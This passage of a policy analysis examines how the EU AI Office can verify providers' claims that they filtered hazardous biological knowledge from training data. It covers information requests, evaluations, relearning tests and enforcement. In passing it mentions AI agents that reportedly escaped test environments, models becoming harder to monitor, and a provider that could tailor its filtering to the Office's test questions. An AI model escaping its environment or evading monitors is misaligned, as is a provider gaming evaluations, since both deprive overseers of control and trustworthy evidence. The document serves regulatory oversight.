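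Companies now publish more documents for legal reasons. In July 2025, the study had to rely on voluntary disclosures. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic had published compliance frameworks that refer to the Code, as well as training-content summaries in the EU's format. These documents make it easier to find out which broad types of data a model was trained on and whether its developer screened that data for illegal content.

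The new documents add little about filtering hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss, from a few weeks after the mapping, is more specific than anything in its 2026 framework or its summary for GPT-6 Astra. One possible reason is that OpenAI had to explain publicly how gpt-oss would stay safe once people could download it, while it can point to classifiers and access controls for its hosted models.

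### Do the disclosures make filtering a "best practice"?

Best practice under the Code depends on what providers accept. Public statements would therefore establish filtering as best practice for a particular risk only if they showed that several providers of models with systemic risk filter for it and consider filtering better than the alternatives. The gpt-oss statement is evidence that OpenAI filtered one model's training data for biological risk, but not that it considers filtering the best method. Anthropic's research does not establish that Anthropic uses filtering in its products.

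OpenAI and Anthropic both describe using classifiers around their hosted models, and both offer security professionals wider access under special programmes. For hosted models, the public evidence that these measures are best practice is stronger than the evidence for filtering.

The public record could still understate how widely providers accept filtering, because they have commercial and security reasons not to disclose it. The AI Office receives confidential Model Reports that must describe all safety mitigations, so it could find that most providers already filter for biological risk when outsiders cannot. Smaller signatories might then have to match a practice they cannot observe.

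Filtering could also gain weight under the Code as part of the state of the art, which does not depend on whether providers accept it. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that experts outside the companies should help decide what counts as state of the art. It proposes that a method should be feasible for providers to adopt, impose a proportionate burden, and be open to independent scrutiny.

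Filtering probably meets the first condition, since two research teams have published working methods for filtering out weapons-related knowledge. Whether it is proportionate depends on the model and on how much useful knowledge the filter removes. Company statements fall short on the third condition, because nobody outside OpenAI can test the claim about gpt-oss from the sentence in the model card. Published experiments therefore do more than company disclosures to make filtering part of the state of the art, even though the experiments used much smaller models.

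## How can the AI Office check a filtering claim, and what can it do?

The AI Office can demand information about a filter and test the filtered model, and the Commission can order measures and impose fines. The Office can find out fairly reliably whether a model has dangerous knowledge. It is much harder to confirm that a filter is the reason a model lacks that knowledge, because there is usually no unfiltered version to compare it with. As of early December 2026, no publicly known enforcement step had concerned training-data filtering.

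### The powers in force since August 2026

The European Commission publishes the current text of *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines.

#### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, "or any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The power to request additional information is more useful for checking a filter, because it covers facts that the provider may never have written down, such as how many hazardous documents the filter missed. A provider that uses a filter as one precaution among many could object that detailed questions about it are unnecessary, since Article 55 does not require filtering. That objection would fail if the provider considers a biological risk acceptable only because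 of its filter.

The Commission can also fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, and every request must mention the possible fine. It is less clear whether the fine covers a false statement in a Model Report, which a signatory sends under a voluntary code and not in reply to a request. The Office can avoid the question by asking for the same information again under Article 91.

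#### Evaluations

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do this if the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. If it is investigating systemic risks, it does not have to request information first.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for evaluations. Access may include source code, the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Office could use the weights to fine-tune a filtered model on virology papers and measure how quickly the missing ability returns. The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging the Office's activity, because the provider could otherwise read the test questions and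 filter its next dataset for exactly those topics.

The list of possible access does not mention training data. The Commission could argue that the rules still cover the data, because the list is open-ended and some employees must have access to it. But the rules concern access to the model, and a dataset is not clearly part of a model. Article 91 is probably the safer route, because it covers any information necessary to assess compliance.

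#### Corrective measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measures where "necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for instance by completing its documentation on data curation. It can tell a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

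The article does not name any mitigation techniques, so the Commission could in theory require a provider to filter its training data. For a finished model, the Commission would have to order a new training run and show that cheaper measures, such as restricting access, were not enough.

A voluntary commitment is a more realistic way to make filtering binding. During a structured dialogue with the Office, a provider can offer to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with the commitments procedure in EU competition law. A company under pressure over biological risk could, for example, promise to filter the pretraining data of its next model. If the company broke the promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

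In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. This power could stop an open-weight release if the Office learned in time that the filter did not work. The Office would probably have to learn this from a source other than the Model Report, which may arrive on the day of release or later.

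#### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or for access to the model restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting any time a case is before the Court. Signatories must keep the detailed description of their mitigations for at least ten years, so the Office could still obtain the description of a filter several years after the model's release.

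### Why is a filter hard to check?

In a filtering claim, the provider says that it removed certain material before training and that the model is less dangerous as a result. Records can support the first statement, but the second depends on what the model would have been like without the filter.

Under the chapter, evaluators receive the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, but a pretraining filter still affects that version. Evaluators have nothing to compare the filtered model with unless the provider also trained a second model that is identical except for its unfiltered data.

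#### The comparison in the Model Report

The Model Report compares a model's risk with and without mitigations, but a filtered model was trained on filtered data in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show the filter's effect. This can mislead the provider as well as the AI Office. If Openco had not had an earlier unfiltered version to test, it might have assumed that its models were weak at virology and stopped filtering the data for the next one.

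Refusals can make the scores harder to interpret. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, assuming that the model was able to help but unwilling. This is cautious for an ordinary model, but a filtered model might refuse because it doesn't know the subject, so the same rule would hide part of the filter's effect. Testers can avoid this by removing the refusal training before the test.

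#### The assessment under Appendix 3.3

Appendix 3.3 ties the thoroughness of testing to how much a signatory relies on a mitigation. This is circular for a pretraining filter, because the signatory can't know how much its decision depends on the filter unless it knows how dangerous the model would be without one. A workable rule would treat the filter as essential whenever the signatory cites it in its justification for accepting the risk.

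The appendix is easier to apply to robustness, because testers can attack the filtered model without having an unfiltered twin.

For many purposes, the Office does not need to know how much the filter reduced a model's risk. If a model cannot help with a biological weapon even after a serious attempt to restore the knowledge, its biological risk is low whether or not the provider filtered. The filter's effect matters more when the tests are less conclusive, for example if the provider uses the filter as evidence that a low score reflects a real lack of ability and not poor testing.

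### What evidence could the Office ask for instead?

The Office could request four kinds of evidence that do not depend on a full-size unfiltered model.

| Evidence | What it could show | Cost | Confidentiality or security problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rules and error rates | What the provider tried to remove, and how often the filter is wrong on labelled examples | Low, because developers normally measure this when they build a filter | A keyword list is also a guide to hazardous material, and the rules may be trade secrets |
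| Samples of removed and retained data | How the filter worked on the real dataset | Moderate, because experts have to read thousands of documents | The removed documents are a collection of dangerous texts, and the retained ones may include personal data or reveal the provider's sources |
| Smaller paired models | How much ability the filter takes away | Two extra training runs at a small fraction of the main run's size | The results reveal little, but repeating the experiment requires the provider's data and training methods |
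| Tests of how easily knowledge returns | How much data and compute an attacker would need | Low for compute, higher for good training material | Testers need the weights and hazardous texts, and may end up with a more dangerous model |

**Error rates** are the easiest to obtain but can mislead. If a dataset of 10 billion documents contains 1 million hazardous ones, a filter that catches 95% of them still leaves 50,000 for the model to learn from. The rate also depends on the examples in the test, and Chen and colleagues found that their most accurate classifier did not produce the most effective filter.

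**Samples** give more direct evidence of what happened in training, but a small random sample is almost useless for checking a filtering claim. In the same example, only one document in 10,000 was hazardous before filtering, so a random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 37% chance of containing no hazardous ones even if the provider had filtered nothing.

The Office could do better by sampling only documents that a broad keyword list flags. If the list flagged 600 million documents, including nearly all the hazardous ones, a sample of 10,000 flagged documents would contain about 17 hazardous ones if the provider had not filtered the data and about one if it had. This method would still miss hazardous documents that contain none of the keywords. The Office would also need proof that the sample came from the dataset the provider used for training. A provider could help by recording a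 digital fingerprint of the final dataset before training starts.

**Paired models**, one trained with the filter and one without, are the closest substitute for an unfiltered version of the provider's model. Training two models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 0.4% of the compute at the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Office could use the results to see whether the filter works on this provider's data, but a small pair may understate the filter's effect, which grew with model size in published experiments.

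**Relearning tests**, in which testers fine-tune the model on the missing subject, are probably the most valuable of the four. They measure the robustness that Measure 5.1 requires and provide indirect evidence about the filter. Models usually recover knowledge quickly if a safeguard only suppressed it, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked much of the filtered knowledge after 10,000 updates. If a supposedly filtered model became skilled at virology after a few hundred updates, the Office would have good reason to ask whether the filter had worked. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered much faster on a different measure, so the Office would need results from comparable models to interpret how quickly a model relearned.

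The attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about 50 dollars. If the cost rises in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about 5,000 dollars. The Office could afford the computation, but it would also have to protect a copy of a commercially valuable model from theft. The procedural rules require outside experts to keep such material confidential and maintain security protocols.

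An unfiltered twin is easier to make in the Code's own example, where a developer removes unfaithful reasoning traces from its fine-tuning data. The developer can fine-tune a second copy of the same pretrained model on the unfiltered traces, which gives the Office a full-size comparison without a second pretraining run. For models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to repeat that stage, which can be expensive.

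This evidence might not reveal that a provider had skipped the filter for part of its data. An employee might know, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. Companies that build on a model can also report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). For example, a company might report that a model had become able to answer questions about enhancing viruses after being fine-tuned on ordinary medical data.

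### What has the Office done so far?

The AI Office has started with requests for information. Mätzler dates the first ones to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this is probably wrong, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

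According to the Mondaq commentary, the AI Office made two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Office asked them for these summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright rules.

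Nemko Digital, a compliance company, lists the safety topics in more detail: preventing people or other AI systems from stealing a model, access for external evaluators, follow-up to their recommendations, and monitoring of use after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Borak quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests also concerned how companies train their models, which probably refers to copyright and training summaries. No public account mentions filtering, but the full text of the questions does not appear to be public, so they could have covered it.

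The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to the commentary on Mondaq, companies may ignore simple requests about certain AI systems. Article 91, which applies to models, has no such exception, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

The Signatory Taskforce met in July 2026, before the enforcement powers began, and filtering was not among the reported topics. One reported topic, monitoring how people use a released model, could still provide evidence about a filter, for example if users repeatedly got detailed answers on a subject the provider claimed to have removed.

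Later steps have concerned AI agents that escaped from test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, citing the German technology site Heise, that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says the Office was still analysing the first replies in November. She adds that on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. It is uncertain how far the Act applies to such incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing.

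One of the Commission's November questions is close to the Code's example of filtering. According to Uuk, it concerned reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If this is partly because their written reasoning is less reliable, the answers could lead to questions about the reasoning traces used in training. No published account suggests that the Commission has asked about those traces yet.

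The Commission is also preparing tests for biological and other weapons-related risks. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the AI Office as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. These evaluations could show whether a filtered model still has dangerous knowledge.

Cleaning training data is also relevant to the AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the recitals behind the ban list cleaning training data as an example of an adequate safeguard. Under the recitals, such safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent prohibited outputs or make them sufficiently unlikely. Authorities may therefore have to judge filtering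 claims about image models, but this would not be enforcement of the Code.

### How much discretion should providers have?

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, criticises the "considerable discretion" providers have over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It finds that providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that the Office can hardly compare their results. It makes nine recommendations, and its priorities include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological misuse, and reports on how well safeguards perform and how robust they are.

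These two recommendations would make filtering claims easier to check. If Openco and a competitor both reported scores on the same test before and after the same fine-tuning attack, the Office could see whose model was better protected. GovAI acknowledges that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. GovAI also belongs to the consortium that develops weapons-related evaluations for the Office, so it has a professional interest in this kind of testing.

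Martino Lena argues more broadly that the Code names the points at which providers must disclose something but leaves them to define what is relevant, so value judgements can look like technical decisions. For example, a strict threshold for a biology filter removes more vaccine research, while a loose one leaves more dangerous material in the dataset, and no accuracy figure determines which error is worse.

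She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which providers have to make such judgements. Providers would identify the step each decision belongs to and state the principles behind it, but remain free to decide as they wish. If the taxonomy included the choice of training data, a provider that did not filter would have to explain why, which the Code does not expressly require now. The Office would still need evidence from tests to check whether the explanation was true.

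Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies. This would be unusually useful for checking filtering, because staff on site could watch a provider build its dataset before training. An evaluator who arrives after training sees only the records and the finished model.

There is a reasonable case for leaving providers some discretion. Martino Lena herself thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so quickly. The chairs of the Code similarly warned in 2024 that a fixed set of mitigations could become outdated. A reporting standard can also encourage bad filters. If the Office compared providers by the share of data they removed, a crude keyword list would look better than a precise classifier, contrary to the preference for targeted methods in recital (f). Error rates are also hard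 to compare when companies use different datasets and definitions of hazardous material.

These arguments are stronger for decisions about how to filter than for decisions about what evidence to report. Requiring providers that rely on a filter to run a relearning test would not dictate which filter they use, and the test costs little compared with training a model. Trust in providers' reports is also limited. Virkkunen told ECO that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A failed filter would be even easier to miss, because nothing visible happens when a model learns from a document that the filter should have removed.

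In the open letter of November 2026, civil society organisations argue that the EU should be able to verify providers' claims because the most demanding obligations rest on self-declarations. According to Uuk, their examples are claims about compute use and evaluation results. Claims about filtering would be a natural addition. The Office can already check filtering claims without a new Code, by using Article 91 to request error rates and relearning results from any provider whose case for accepting a risk depends on a filter.
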